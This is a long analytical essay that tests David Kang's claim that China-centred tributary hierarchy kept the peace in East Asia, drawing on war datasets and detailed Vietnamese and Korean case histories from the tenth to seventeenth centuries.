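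The choice of which states to include matters more. If Kang defines the group by culture, he can exclude a warlike neighbour as too foreign, and the pattern he wants to explain is then partly a product of his categories. He can't easily exclude the Manchus and Zunghars for lacking states. Hui points out that his own book describes the Manchus as having laws and a bureaucracy, and the Zunghars as having a "state-like apparatus of rule". If the test were sending tribute instead, many Mongols would qualify too.

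Including Champa would also change the count. Kang and colleagues code Vietnam's capture of the Cham capital in 1446 as an interstate war, but they leave it out of the major wars because Champa isn't one of the four states. For the same reason, Vietnam's gradual conquest of the whole country doesn't add to the total of two major wars.

### Comparing East Asia with Europe

A comparison with Europe needs the same rules for classifying wars in both regions. Christopher Fettweis, a political scientist at Tulane, has written such rules for wars since 1500. His *Early Modern War Codebook* (2025) defines an internal war as a struggle over who leads a polity, and an international war as any fight between peoples who consider themselves different. Fettweis thinks the usual distinction between states and other groups means little in this period, so he treats nomads the same way as states.

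Fettweis's *Early Modern War Dataset 1.0* lists eighteen international wars in Europe and two in East Asia from 1500 to 1525. In both East Asian wars, the Ming were fighting off invaders from the north or west. The dataset places Vietnam in Southeast Asia, but all of Vietnam's wars in these years were internal. The period is only a quarter of a century, but it supports Kang. Even if East Asia's wars with nomads are counted, Europe had far more international wars, and neither East Asian war was between any of his four states.

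Part of the gap comes from the size of the states. The eighteen European wars that Fettweis counts include a fight over the succession in part of Bavaria and a feud between German princes and a bishop. Japanese warlords fought each other with large armies throughout these years, but Fettweis counts this as one internal war, though he notes that it could be divided into dozens of wars. If each Japanese domain had counted as a state, as the German principalities did, East Asia would look much more violent.

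Europe also had more states that could fight one another. Four states can form six pairs, while twenty can form 190. In *Pax Sinica AD 1368-1841*, a blog post on Kang's book, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin notes that wars destroyed more than 90% of Europe's states between 1450 and 1900, mostly as larger states absorbed smaller ones. China had gone through much the same process many centuries earlier. By 1368 most of the land that Chinese states had once fought over belonged to a single empire, so historians recorded fighting there as rebellion rather than as war between states.

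The Chinese source lists 464 internal conflicts, far more than it lists with any foreign opponent, so a person living in China was not necessarily safer than one living in Europe. Kang's claim concerns only wars between states, and he seems to be right about those.

### The missing comparison

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test whether hierarchy causes peace. They would need to compare Vietnam's relations with China in periods with and without hierarchy, and they find no period without it in their four centuries of data.

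They depart from this later in the same article, where they write that the stability of the relationship rests largely on "the pacifying nature of the hierarchic tributary system". In the 2016 article, Kang and colleagues go further and claim direct evidence that hierarchies owe their stability to cultural consensus rather than just to unequal power. But a count of violent incidents doesn't measure consensus or power. It can show that the peace existed, which any of the explanations would predict.

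Hui cites the political scientist Manjeet Pardesi, who thinks the gap in power and the long distances were enough to make war extremely unlikely. Turchin, who likes Kang's theory, also thinks distance mattered a lot. He thinks Korea and Vietnam lay just beyond the range at which China could comfortably rule, and compares China's decision to leave them alone with Rome's decision to give up on Germania.

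Hui also makes the reverse argument. If shared norms and institutions were there all along, they can't explain why peace held in most decades and broke down in others, so something else must have changed before each war.

The small number of wars makes these problems worse. The four states fought only two wars among themselves in 474 years. If wars broke out at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from one every 65 years to one every 2,000. No statistical method could separate the effects of rank, power, distance and culture with so few cases.

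The obvious comparison is with the tenth to thirteenth centuries, when the region and its Confucian officials were much the same but the Song had to treat some neighbours as equals or superiors. If an accepted Chinese hierarchy kept the peace, there should have been more war without it. There probably was, but China was also weaker and had stronger rivals, so we couldn't tell whether the missing hierarchy or the different balance of power was responsible. Some of those rivals also agreed with the Song on terms that didn't place China above them, and then kept the peace for generations.

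The Song invaded Vietnam twice after first granting its rulers investiture, so formal rank alone evidently didn't keep China out.

Europe offers many more wars to study, but it differed from East Asia in nearly every way that might matter. Besides lacking a dominant state, it had different religions. In the 2014 article, Kang argues that East Asia avoided religious wars because people could follow Buddhism, Confucianism and Daoism at once, which made it hard for a ruler to mobilise one faith against another. If he is right, some of Europe's extra wars had nothing to do with its lack of a hierarchy.

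Kang's argument relies mainly on a comparison with China's northern frontier, which usefully holds China and the period constant. However, the northern peoples were more mobile than the Koreans or Vietnamese, and Kang himself points out that their borders with China were also different. China had agreed borders with Korea and Vietnam for centuries, while in the north one side's control gradually faded into the other's across a broad zone. Two states with a settled border have less to fight about, whether or not one formally submits to the other.

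Japan may be a better case, and it falls within the period. It had only intermittent tributary relations with the Ming, who expelled it from their order in 1621, according to Kang's book. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan until 1868, then set up their own diplomatic order with Japan at the centre. China and Japan therefore had no agreed ranking for more than two centuries, and they did not fight during that time. The sea between them made an invasion difficult, as Hideyoshi had discovered, and the two governments had little to do with each other. Japan's case shows that two of Kang's four states could stay at peace without an agreed hierarchy, but not that hierarchy was useless to Korea and Vietnam, which shared a land border with China.

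## Whether submission protected Vietnam

Vietnam shared a land border with China. After it became independent, Chinese armies invaded it four times, in 981, 1076, 1406 and 1788, not counting the Mongol invasions. Its rulers had acknowledged the Chinese emperor before each invasion, and they eventually did so again afterward.

Kang and colleagues still credit the tributary relationship with keeping Vietnam safe. They cite Vietnam's lack of northern defences and the lack of Chinese debates about conquest, and argue that Ming and Qing armies came only when a legitimate Vietnamese ruler asked for them. Hui thinks China left Vietnam alone because Chinese armies had lost there.

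### The Song border

Investiture in the 970s gave Vietnam's new rulers only a few years of peace. The Song attacked while one ruling family was replacing another, but the attack failed. The new king, Le Hoan, sent tribute in 983, and the Song emperor granted him an estate of more than 4,000 families.

*Distinguishing between China and Vietnam* (Anderson, 2013) traces the second war to the frontier, where Chinese settlers were moving south while Vietnam's Ly dynasty tightened its hold on the upland communities. In 1069 the Ly ruler renamed his kingdom Dai Viet, or Great Viet, and stopped using Song reign dates in his proclamations, which the Song court took as a provocation. In 1075 the Vietnamese commander Ly Thuong Kiet, expecting an attack, struck first by land and sea and captured the garrison at Yongzhou, now Nanning. The Song counter-attacked late the next year, but Ly Thuong Kiet's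 defences north of the capital, Thang Long (now Hanoi), kept them out of the city.

By 1086 the Chinese and Vietnamese courts had mapped their border. According to Anderson, no Chinese court had negotiated a border before, and only one challenge to this one succeeded over the next eight centuries. Kang and colleagues date Vietnam's formal status as a tributary state from 1174, almost ninety years after the border was mapped.

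Kang could fairly say that the trouble began when the Ly stopped showing formal deference. But they stopped partly because they felt strong enough to, and the Song accepted a border only after failing to take the Ly capital.

### How the Ming came to invade

Ming China initially held Vietnam in high favour. In 1369, Vietnam's Tran dynasty was the first foreign government to congratulate the new emperor, while Korea's rulers were still close to the Mongols. Ming officials were still mentioning this at the end of the Ming (Baldanza, *Ming China and Vietnam*, 2016).

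In practice, the Tran did not always do what the Ming asked. In 1395 the Ming asked them for 50,000 soldiers and fifty elephants to help put down rebellions in southern China, and then for eunuchs, monks and massage girls. The Tran made excuses and sent a smaller force, and they mostly ignored the second request.

The next year a chieftain in Guangxi complained that the Vietnamese had taken five counties from him. *Ming China and Its Border with Annam* (Shin 2007) describes the embassy the Ming sent to recover them. Its leader cited Chinese histories going back to a bronze pillar that a Han general had supposedly put up to mark the border. The Vietnamese replied that nobody knew where the pillar had stood, and that the counties had long been paying them taxes. The envoys went home without the counties. Some officials then proposed a war, but the first Ming emperor, who had told his descendants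 not to invade Vietnam, refused.

Vietnam kept the disputed land, evaded a demand for troops and went on fighting Champa against Ming orders, all without punishment. The Ming invaded within ten years, although Vietnam was behaving more submissively by then.

By then both countries had new rulers. In China the Yongle emperor had overthrown his nephew in 1402. In Vietnam the minister Ho Quy Ly had deposed the last Tran king in 1400 and then made his son, Ho Han Thuong, emperor. In 1403 Ho Han Thuong asked the Ming to recognise him. He said the Tran line had died out and that he was related to it through his mother. The Yongle emperor and his advisers had doubts but recognised him within a year. In 1405, Shin notes, the Ho also ceded fifty-nine villages, perhaps to appease the emperor.

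In 1404 Ho Quy Ly and Ho Han Thuong began travelling around the country to strengthen its defences rather than rely on appeasement. When Ho Han Thuong asked his advisers about war, his elder brother answered that he did not fear war itself but feared that the people were not on their side.

Later that year a man calling himself Tran Thien Binh arrived at the Ming court. He claimed to be a Tran prince and said that Ho Quy Ly had murdered the king. If he was telling the truth, the Ho had tricked the emperor into recognising a usurper. The Ho agreed to accept him as king, and in the spring of 1406 about 5,000 Chinese soldiers escorted him over the border.

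The fullest Chinese account of what happened next is in the *Yong-le* section of the *Ming Shi-lu*, the Ming court's official chronicle. Vietnamese officials met the escort with grain, cattle and wine, and cheering crowds lined the road. Farther on, the road climbed through forest too dense for the soldiers to keep their ranks, and it began to rain heavily. Vietnamese troops ambushed the escort, seized the claimant and destroyed the bridge ahead. Their commander then bowed from a distance and said that his people would never dare to oppose the great nation or harm the imperial army, that the dead man had been a commoner and an impostor, and that his king would send the emperor an apology.

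The ambush was carried out with deference, but it infuriated the emperor. In the *Ming Shi-lu* entry for 18 July 1406, he lists the Ho family's crimes for his generals, saying they had killed the Tran kings, usurped a dynastic title, invaded Champa and encroached on Chinese land. Kang and colleagues write that he sent an army of 215,000 men in 1407. The *Ming Shi-lu* gives an implausible figure of 800,000, and a victory report in it dates the army's advance to November 1406. By June 1407 the army had captured Ho Quy Ly and his sons.

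### Who invited the Ming?

Kang and colleagues write that this intervention "came at the request of the properly invested Vietnamese leader", but this is wrong, and their own narrative contradicts it. Ho Quy Ly had deposed the Tran king six years before the invasion, so the appeal came from a member of the royal family who was not on the throne. Baldanza's account also contradicts the claim, because the ruler the Ming recognized in 1406 was Ho Han Thuong, whom they went on to overthrow.

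The man who did appeal may not have been royal. The Ho identified him as a former servant of the Tran family, though they had strong reasons to lie. But once the Ming court wanted a war, it also had strong reasons to believe he was royal.

The claim is no stronger as a general rule. Kang and colleagues say that properly invested kings prompted "the only three" Chinese interventions in Vietnam, but they then describe four, two major and two minor. Only the Qing intervention of 1788 clearly fits, since the Qing had recognised the Le king and his mother asked for help.

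A weaker version of their argument is still defensible. The Ming did invade to uphold the hierarchy, at least at first. Shin thinks the Yongle emperor cared less about the border than about Vietnamese deception and the attacks on Champa, both of which defied his authority as suzerain. The emperor was himself a usurper, which probably made him sensitive to challenges to that authority. But if Shin is right, the hierarchy gave him his reason to invade. His father had not thought an unresolved land dispute with Vietnam was worth a war.

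### From province back to tributary

The Ming had promised to restore the Tran. After winning, they announced that no Tran heirs were left and made Vietnam a province.

The general Zhang Fu helped bring about the Ming annexation by sending the emperor a petition in which more than 1,100 prominent Vietnamese supposedly asked to rejoin China. Baldanza thinks the petition probably had some basis in fact. Vietnamese society was deeply divided, leading officials who had served the Tran sided with the Ming, and the Ming could not have held the country for twenty years without local help.

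Tran heirs did come forward, but deference did not win them recognition, because the emperor already governed Vietnam through his own officials and had no use for a tributary king there. One heir, Tran Quy Khoang, sent two envoys to ask for recognition, and the emperor had them killed. In 1411 he tried again, sending local products, along with a gold statue and a silver one to stand in for a personal visit. This time the Ming offered to make him a commissioner in their provincial government. He kept fighting, and in 1414 Ming troops caught him in Laos and beheaded him.

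Le Loi, a landholder from Thanh Hoa in the south of the country, began a rebellion in 1418 and used submission to gain time. After the Ming badly defeated him in 1422, he sued for peace. The court later pardoned him and appointed him prefect of his home region. According to another *Ming Shi-lu* entry, for year 1, month 11, day 26, Le Loi replied that he would take up the post when the cool autumn weather came, then asked for a different one because of a grievance against a colleague. Meanwhile, his men had surrounded a Ming-held subprefecture and killed its prefect.

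In 1427 Le Loi defeated a Ming force of 100,000 at the Chi Lang pass. The Ming commander, Wang Tong, made a pact with him and marched out without waiting for the court's permission. According to the record for 3 January 1428, which NUS publishes in translation, 86,640 officials, soldiers and family members returned to China, and Le Loi kept some others behind.

Kang and colleagues, following the historian Keith Taylor, give the Ming court more credit for the withdrawal, saying it had decided that Vietnam was an unnecessary distraction. The court was certainly losing interest. But Wang Tong left without orders, just after the relief army was defeated, so he wasn't carrying out a policy of restraint.

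Le Loi could now have broken with China altogether, but he told the Ming that he would be content to be a vassal and pay tribute. Taylor dates his recognition as king to 1431, although in the edict that Kang and colleagues quote, the emperor only orders him to take charge of the country "temporarily". The word saved the emperor some embarrassment, and Le Loi controlled the country regardless. Relations stayed quiet for the rest of the century apart from quarrels along the border.

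The Ming handled those quarrels differently from how they had acted in 1406. In 1438 raiders from a chieftaincy on the Vietnamese side seized people, livestock and land on the Chinese side. The emperor demanded their return, but he treated the matter as a fight between two chieftains rather than as an offence by the Vietnamese king. In 1472 the court told officials from both countries to work out the proper boundary together. When nearly three hundred households from an area under direct Ming rule transferred their allegiance to Vietnam, however, the court insisted on getting them back.

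### Mac Dang Dung at the border

In 1527 Mac Dang Dung overthrew the Le, much as Ho Quy Ly had overthrown the Tran. The Ming court took little notice for ten years, and then its officials argued furiously about it.

Baldanza finds that heated debate preceded every Ming decision about Vietnam and sometimes brought the government close to a standstill. Some officials regarded the country as a lost colony, and others as a barbarian kingdom that was none of their business. Lin Xiyuan, who served near the border, pressed for war in the hope of annexing territory and argued that Vietnam had always belonged to the empire. Tang Zhou, a vice-minister, submitted seven reasons not to go to war there again. One was that a natural boundary separated Chinese from foreigners, just as one separated heaven from earth.

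By 1540 the Ming had assembled about 100,000 men on the border. Mac Dang Dung, who had already rejected a settlement that would have placed him under the Le, came to the frontier with around forty of his officials to surrender. Yamazaki (2013), in *Maritime Interaction Between China and Vietnam Before and After the Diplomatic Crisis*, places the surrender at the Zhennan Pass, whose name means the gate for pacifying the south. The Vietnamese nobles walked through the gate, took off their shoes and presented a letter of surrender to the emperor's representatives, though in other accounts they crawled.

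The Ming also made Mac Dang Dung return four settlements they regarded as theirs. They formally abolished his kingdom, giving it an old Tang name and appointing him a frontier official, and then their army went home. Mac Dang Dung had passed the throne to his son ten years earlier, and his family kept ruling as before.

Many Vietnamese historians condemned his return of land as surrender and betrayal, according to Southeast Asian Archaeology's *Controversial border and territory issues between the Mac dynasty* (2022), which summarises a paper on the episode. Taylor calls it a small concession for peace. That seems the better judgement, because the Mac were fighting a civil war against the Le and could hardly have fought the Ming as well.

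Baldanza thinks that the surrender differed little from other ceremonies for renewing relations, and that the meeting was fairly friendly. Jiang Yigui, one of the Ming officials present, had worked hard to prevent a war. An illustrated Ming album about him credits him with achieving in one morning what eight years of effort had not. The ceremony gave him and his colleagues a success to report, which they needed as badly as Mac Dang Dung needed recognition.

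This is the strongest example of submission working as protection. Mac Dang Dung humbled himself because the Ming had an army on the border, but his submission gave them a reason to send it home. It is much less certain that they would otherwise have invaded, since so many of their own officials opposed it.

The relationship later brought the Mac some land. In the early 1580s their king complained that people from two Chinese chieftaincies were encroaching on Vietnamese territory. The Ming ceded him more than 120 villages, apparently to be rid of the problem.

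Submission also made Vietnam harder to reunite, because it protected a dynasty against its Vietnamese rivals rather than protecting the country as a whole. When the Le drove the Mac from the capital in 1592, the Mac appealed to the Ming. The Ming recognised the Le ruler as administrator of the country but also settled the Mac in Cao Bang, on the northern border, where the family held out until 1677.

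### The Qing defeat

In 1788 the rebel leader Nguyen Hue threatened the Le dynasty, and the Qianlong emperor agreed to help the king his own court had recognised. Taylor thinks Qianlong took his duty as an overlord seriously and had no interest in land. Qianlong approved a limited expedition, which put the king back in his palace.

The Le king then begged the Qing troops to advance against Nguyen Hue, but they were preparing to leave. Nguyen Hue rushed his armies north and drove the Qing troops across the Red River. The scholars on his staff promptly sent the Qing court apologies, tribute and humble letters. Qianlong then abandoned the Le and named Nguyen Hue king.

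Kang and colleagues sum up the episode by writing that "the Chinese left immediately". The Chinese had planned to leave, but Nguyen Hue forced them out sooner. Qianlong probably never meant to annex Vietnam, but if the expedition had succeeded, Chinese soldiers would have decided who ruled the country. Nguyen Hue's army overturned their choice, and his apology persuaded the emperor to accept the result.

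### Bargaining over a name

In 1802 another leader, Nguyen Phuc Anh, defeated Nguyen Hue's successors and united the country from the Chinese border to the Mekong delta. He asked the Qing to recognise him and to change his country's name from Annan (the Chinese form of Annam, meaning "the settled south") to Nan Yue.

The Jiaqing emperor was alarmed because the ancient kingdom of Nan Yue had covered northern Vietnam and also Guangdong and Guangxi, two of his own provinces. He suspected the new king was testing how much he could get away with. He refused and told his officials to tighten border security.

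According to the Vietnamese annals, Nguyen Phuc Anh sent three more letters and threatened to do without investiture if he couldn't have the name. The Qing annals describe the same letters as sincere and deferential. Each court had a reputation to protect, so the letters' actual tone may have been somewhere between the two accounts.

The emperor resolved the problem by reversing the two words to make Yue Nan, or Viet Nam in Vietnamese. He explained that putting "Nan" second marked the country's new status as a tributary, but according to the Vietnamese annals, it showed the country extending southward under a new mandate. The Qing invested Nguyen Phuc Anh in June 1803, and afterwards neither court used the name much. The Qing went back to "Annan", and the Vietnamese court preferred "the Great South".

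Baldanza calls the dispute a draw. It is the clearest example in Vietnam's history of a ruler using deference as leverage. Nguyen Phuc Anh threatened to withhold deference, which the emperor evidently wanted, as Kang would expect. However, he was bargaining with a court that had lost an army in Vietnam only fourteen years earlier, so he could probably risk being difficult.

### Defences and debates

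The other two parts of Kang and colleagues' case depend on what they did not find. Most of the military preparations in the Vietnamese chronicle are troop movements against rivals at home, and few concern the northern border.

They are broadly right that Vietnam wasn't afraid of China after 1428. Shin finds that the Ming also left the border mostly to native chieftains and were not prepared to commit regular troops. Two governments that expected to fight each other would hardly have relied on local chieftains to guard their border, especially when some of them changed sides.

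But Vietnam prepared for war when war looked likely, as Ly Thuong Kiet did in the 1070s and the Ho did from 1404. Past wars also gave later rulers little reason to invest in forts. The Ming defeated the Ho within months, even though the Ho were well prepared. The Tran had done much better against the Mongols by abandoning their capital and letting the invaders go hungry in it, and Le Loi had worn the Ming down over a decade. A king who had learned from this and feared China might buy guns rather than build walls in the north. The historian Sun Laichen, whom Baldanza cites, argues that the Ming occupation helped turn early Le Vietnam into a "gunpowder state".

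The claim that Chinese officials did not debate conquest is weaker, because Lin Xiyuan argued for annexing Vietnam more than a century after the Ming withdrawal. He lost the argument, and his superiors demoted him.

Lin also complicates Hui's claim that China no longer considered Vietnam a lost province after 1428. Baldanza finds that nostalgia for Chinese rule over the Red River delta lasted into the late Ming. The defeat seems to have made annexation a minority opinion but not an unthinkable one. It also didn't stop the Qing from sending troops in 1788, though by then they wanted only to restore a king.

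### Submission after victory

Vietnamese rulers often submitted to China just after defeating it, the opposite of what we would expect if the strong simply forced submission on the weak.

| Who submitted | Military position | What China did next |
|---|---|---|
| Le Hoan, 983 | Had beaten the Song | Granted him an estate |
| Ho Han Thuong, 1403–1405 | Had not yet fought the Ming | Recognised him, then invaded |
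| Tran Quy Khoang, 1411 | Rebel in an occupied country | Offered him a provincial post, later executed him |
| Le Loi, 1428 | Had beaten the Ming | Recognised his rule |
| Mac Dang Dung, 1540 | Fighting a civil war, with a Ming army at the border | Recognised him at a lower rank |
| Nguyen Hue, 1789 | Had beaten the Qing | Named him king |

All three rulers who submitted after a victory kept their countries. Of the three who submitted without one, only Mac Dang Dung did. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Ho also ruined their own submission by ambushing the emperor's escort. But the pattern favours Hui's explanation of why Vietnam governed itself. Vietnamese soldiers, rather than polite letters, eventually drove out the armies China sent to decide who ruled there.

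Anderson reaches a compatible conclusion. He thinks Vietnamese rulers used tribute to protect their independence. He finds that they often resumed tribute even when they could defend themselves well, and fought when they had run out of options within the relationship. He divides the history into periods by whether each country was strong or weak, but these labels are of limited help here because he counts Vietnam as weak until 1427 and strong from the year it won.

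The fact that the winners submitted at all lends some support to Kang and colleagues, since a shared belief in the hierarchy could explain it. They also offer a more practical explanation, writing that Le Loi became a tributary "to ensure peace". China could replace an army much more easily than Vietnam could, and a humiliated emperor might well have sent another. An apology from the victor gave him an excuse not to. In terms of the cost argument, the tribute made peace look better than revenge after the victory had already made conquest look expensive.

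Vietnam's history therefore gives little reason to expect that submission will protect a tributary that cannot win the first war. Korea was in that position in 1637, when its king surrendered to the Manchus.

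## What submission cost Korea and what it bought

King Injo surrendered to the Qing in 1637 after losing the war completely, yet he kept his throne, and his dynasty lasted until 1910. Because Korea's rulers never beat the Ming or the Qing, its history is a better guide to what submission can do for a country that would lose a war than the history of Vietnam, whose rulers mostly kept their self-rule by beating Chinese armies.

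Submission was a heavy burden at first. Korea sent horses, silver and people to the Ming dynasty, and its loyalty to the dynasty was one reason the Manchus invaded it.

### The army that turned back

Koryo, the dynasty before Choson, got on badly with the Ming. *The Return from Wihwado*, a chapter in a biography of Yi Songgye, describes how the Ming refused for ten years to recognise Koryo's King U and demanded enormous tribute after Koreans killed a Ming envoy. One demand was for 5,000 horses, 40,000 bolts of cotton and 10,000 rolls of silk, and a later one was for 1,000 virgins, 1,000 boys and 1,000 eunuchs.

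Early in 1388 the Ming emperor announced that he would set up a command post at the Ch'ollyong pass, well south of the Yalu River, and take over land in northern Korea that the Mongols had once held. Ch'oe Yong, the general who dominated Koryo's court, wanted to attack the Ming in Liaodong, across the Yalu. When one nobleman advised against it, Ch'oe had him beaten and killed.

Yi Songgye preferred a trade in which Koryo would give up its claims north of the Yalu if the Ming stayed out of the land to the south. He sent an official to the border with this offer, and the Ming replied that they couldn't withdraw the decree but would build only north of the river for now. So Korea was already close to a settlement when King U ordered the attack. This version comes largely from histories that Yi's own dynasty compiled, and the dynasty had good reason to make him look prudent and King U unhinged.

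Yi gave the king four objections: a small country shouldn't attack a large one, summer was the wrong season to raise an army, Japanese pirates would take advantage of the army's absence, and the rains would loosen the glue in the bows and spread disease. He was right about the pirates. About eighty of their ships began plundering the south on the day the army left.

Yi and a fellow commander led about 50,000 men as far as Wihwa, an island in the Yalu, and turned back. According to Lee Sang-hoon's *From the Uihwado Retreat to the Fall of Gaegyeong*, they were outside the capital about ten days later and fighting Ch'oe's troops two days after that. They deposed King U, and according to Wikipedia's *Wihwado Retreat*, Ch'oe was later executed. Yi took the throne himself in 1392.

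Hui describes the outcome as a bargain in which Choson pledged submission and kept the disputed land without a fight. That is roughly what happened, but it took years to win over the Ming emperor. Kyu-chul Lee notes in *Communications between Joseon Korea and Ming China through the Liaodong Region* that the new king's envoys made a point of telling the Ming that he had stopped the attack on them. The next year the emperor accused the king of spying, bribing Ming officers and luring five hundred people across the Yalu. The emperor had a Korean envoy beaten almost to death for bad posture and closed the border to Korean missions. In 1394 he accused Choson of raiding the Chinese coast and threatened war.

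*His Thunderous and Earth-Shaking Reputation Spread All Over the World*, a later chapter of the biography, describes the king's replies. He complained in private that the emperor was treating him like a child, but wrote that he was "ashamed to the point of sweating" and blamed any rudeness on his poor education. He rounded up 504 Jurchens who had crossed into Korea and sent them back in shackles, but he kept the ethnic Koreans. When the emperor demanded twenty-five named men, he refused to hand them over and gave the Ming envoys silk robes and five eunuchs instead. Meanwhile, he filled granaries along the border and recruited Jurchen chiefs. Kyu-chul Lee thinks the emperor's suspicions had some basis, because Choson did send at least one of the groups of spies.

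In the end the king sent his son Yi Bangwon, the future King T'aejong, who met the emperor three times and charmed him. The emperor reopened the border and let Choson send three or four missions a year, although he had originally wanted one every three years. Both sides gradually came to treat the Yalu and Tumen rivers as the border.

In a 1394 letter, the emperor wrote that a large army would harm many people and that Korea's seas and mountains made it a natural fortress, which helps to explain why he never carried out his threats. The first reason may have been for show. The second is unusually direct evidence that the cost of an invasion deterred him, since he gained nothing by admitting this to a country he was threatening. Still, the Korean king's apologies gave him a dignified way to back down, and by giving up Liaodong the Koreans removed the best reason for a war.

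T'aejong continued his father's policy, later giving instructions to serve the Ming with integrity while strengthening the forts. By the reign of his son Sejong, 22,000 soldiers from the central army regularly served on the northern frontier. They were there mainly to control the Jurchens, but they would also have made an invasion harder.

### Horses, silver and people

The Ming wanted Korean horses above all, because they were still fighting the Mongols. Kyu-chul Lee finds that the last Koryo king sent them 10,000 and that Choson sent two batches of 1,000 in its first few months. In 1423, Sejong sent another 10,000. The Ming paid for some of these. In 1393 they told Choson they were sending one bolt of silk and one of cotton for each of 9,880 horses, which sounds more like a compulsory sale than a gift. When the emperor complained about the horses' quality, Choson's founder answered that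 the Ming had asked for so many that the good ones were running out.

In 1429 Sejong persuaded the Ming court to accept local products instead of the gold and silver, which removed another burden. The demands for people stopped soon afterwards. Im Sang-hun (2017), in *Early Ming Dynasty, Joseon Women's Life in the Ming Palace*, counts seven occasions on which the Yongle and Xuande emperors made Choson send unmarried women, 114 in all. Some became concubines and others prepared food. According to Im, many of them either died in a violent palace scandal or were forced to die when an emperor did.

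One of these girls was twelve. *Kongnyo of the Early Joseon Dynasty and Benefits to the Relative Family* traces her to a family in central Korea and finds that all five of her uncles became county magistrates or higher. Im's later article, *Korean-Chinese Relations in Early Ming Dynasty and Women-Tribute*, treats the demands as a political tool as well as a way to satisfy imperial appetite, since the women's relatives could act as go-betweens. The families gained something from the arrangement, though most would probably not have chosen it.

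The actual total was far smaller than the 3,000 people the Ming had demanded from Koryo at once. But the practice frightened more families than that total suggests, because Choson banned marriages nationwide while officials made their selection. Hui cites Ji-Young Lee's judgement that the early Ming had adopted some of the Mongols' most notorious habits, including human tribute. Peterson (2019) notes that the Ming court demanded more at the start of Choson than it did later.

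The number of missions fell too. Korea's 1,072 missions to the Ming were heavily concentrated in the early reigns.

| Ming reign | Korean missions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yongle, 1403–1424 | 227 | 10.3 |
| Xuande, 1426–1435 | 86 | 8.6 |
| Chenghua, 1465–1487 | 105 | 4.6 |
| Jiajing, 1522–1566 | 130 | 2.9 |
| Wanli, 1573–1619 | 144 | 3.1 |

Choson also had to entertain Ming envoys, some of them Korean-born eunuchs whom earlier kings had sent to China as boys. Of the 186 Ming missions to Korea, 86 arrived during the reigns of T'aejong and Sejong, between 1400 and 1450. Only six came during King Chungjong's thirty-eight-year reign in the following century.

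We shouldn't count every mission as a cost, though. Choson had pressed to send more of them than the first Ming emperor wanted, so its kings evidently thought the trade, news and recognition were worth the expense, but they didn't consider sending women worthwhile.

By about 1450, Choson had got rid of most of the burdens of submission while keeping most of the benefits. It was also free to act as a superior to others. Jurchen chiefs and Japanese islanders brought tribute to its court, and on New Year's Day 1398 several of them presented their gifts there together.

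### Help against Japan, on Ming terms

Korea's submission brought its largest benefit in 1592, when Hideyoshi invaded and China fought on Korea's side. Estimates of the size of Hideyoshi's army vary widely. Kang has put it at more than 160,000 men in print and at 300,000 when he spoke to ChinaTalk, while Hansen gives 500,000, against a combined Chinese and Korean army of 160,000. Hansen's figure is hard to believe. Kang's lower figure is probably close to the number who crossed in the first invasion, and his higher one seems to include troops who waited in Japan.

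The Japanese took Seoul within three weeks, and King Sonjo fled to the Chinese border. The Ming first sent a few thousand men, who lost badly at Pyongyang. Early in 1593 a second army of roughly 40,000 recaptured the city using cannon, which the Japanese mostly lacked. The Koreans did much of the fighting, especially at sea, where their navy cut off Japanese supplies. Kang told ChinaTalk that Admiral Yi Sunsin beat fleets of 300 ships with only 13. Three hundred is a high estimate, but nobody disputes that Yi was badly outnumbered.

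The Ming had more than one reason to help Korea. Hasumi Moriyoshi, in a research note on the Manchus and the war, writes that the court feared a direct attack on Beijing and hurried to strengthen the coast at Tianjin, the nearest port. He also thinks it sent troops to save face as Korea's suzerain. So we can't tell from the rescue whether Korea's loyalty alone would have brought help. That loyalty hadn't earned much trust either, since some Ming officials at first suspected that the Koreans were helping Hideyoshi.

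When Korea accepted Ming soldiers, it also had to accept Ming decisions about the war. After losing a battle north of Seoul in 1593, the Ming opened peace talks with the Japanese and largely left the Koreans out, even though Hideyoshi was demanding Korea's four southern provinces. Ming commanders stopped Korean troops from attacking the Japanese as they withdrew. The following year, Ming officials pressed Sonjo to support a peace he opposed. The talks collapsed in 1596, the Japanese attacked again in 1597, and the Ming had to send another large army.

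So for several years Choson had no control over when its war would end. Hui notes Ji-Young Lee's finding that the Ming at one point considered annexing Korea. They didn't, and Choson recovered its freedom when their army left. Without that army it might well have lost far more. But a protector that pays for most of a war will expect to decide when it ends, and Choson could not overrule the Ming.

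Rescuing Korea also weakened the Ming. Hasumi counts the men and money they spent there among the remote causes of the dynasty's fall. Nurhaci, the Jurchen leader whose successors would replace the Ming, had also offered to send troops, but the Koreans turned him down.

### Caught between the Ming and the Manchus

Nurhaci went to war with the Ming in 1618, and the Ming asked Choson to return the favour. King Kwanghaegun reluctantly sent about 13,000 men. The Manchus defeated them in 1619, and the Korean commander surrendered. Kwanghaegun then tried to stay on good terms with both sides.

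In 1623 his nephew Injo overthrew him, partly on the grounds that he had betrayed the Ming. Chinese emperors were supposed to punish violent usurpations like this. According to Samurai Archives, which follows Ji-Young Lee, the Ming moved quickly to recognise Injo because they wanted his help against the Manchus. Recognition strengthened Injo at home, but it also tied him to a dynasty that was losing to the Manchus.

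The Manchus first invaded Korea in 1627, four months after Hong Taiji succeeded his father Nurhaci. According to Mi-ryung Song's *The Rule of Hong Taiji and the Use of Policies toward Joseon*, the immediate reasons were that the Manchu economy was in trouble after severe famines and that the Ming general Mao Wenlong had troops stationed on Korean territory. Hunger might have led the Manchus to raid Korea whichever power it honoured, but Mao's troops were there because Korea was on the Ming side.

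Korean diplomacy had little to do with how the invasion ended. Hong Taiji's cousin Amin, who led it, wanted to march on Seoul and stay there, apparently to rule independently. He invited another prince to settle in Korea with him. The other commanders wanted to take their prisoners home, because the Manchus were also fighting the Ming and the Mongols. When Amin put the question to the ministers of the eight Manchu army divisions, all but those of his own division voted to leave. The other commanders made peace without him, and Choson agreed to treat the Manchu ruler as a brother.

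Choson was now trying to be a younger brother to the Manchus and a subject of their enemy, the Ming. In 1629 the Manchus broke through to Beijing, and Injo sent weapons to the Ming instead of the usual gifts, according to the catalogue entry for Academia Sinica's *Tributary Memorial from Korea*. From 1633 the Manchus complained that Korean tribute was too small and that Choson was sheltering fugitives. They wanted Choson to supply troops and ships for use against the Ming and to cut all ties with the Ming. They also heard that Choson was building a fortress near the border, supposedly to defend against Japan.

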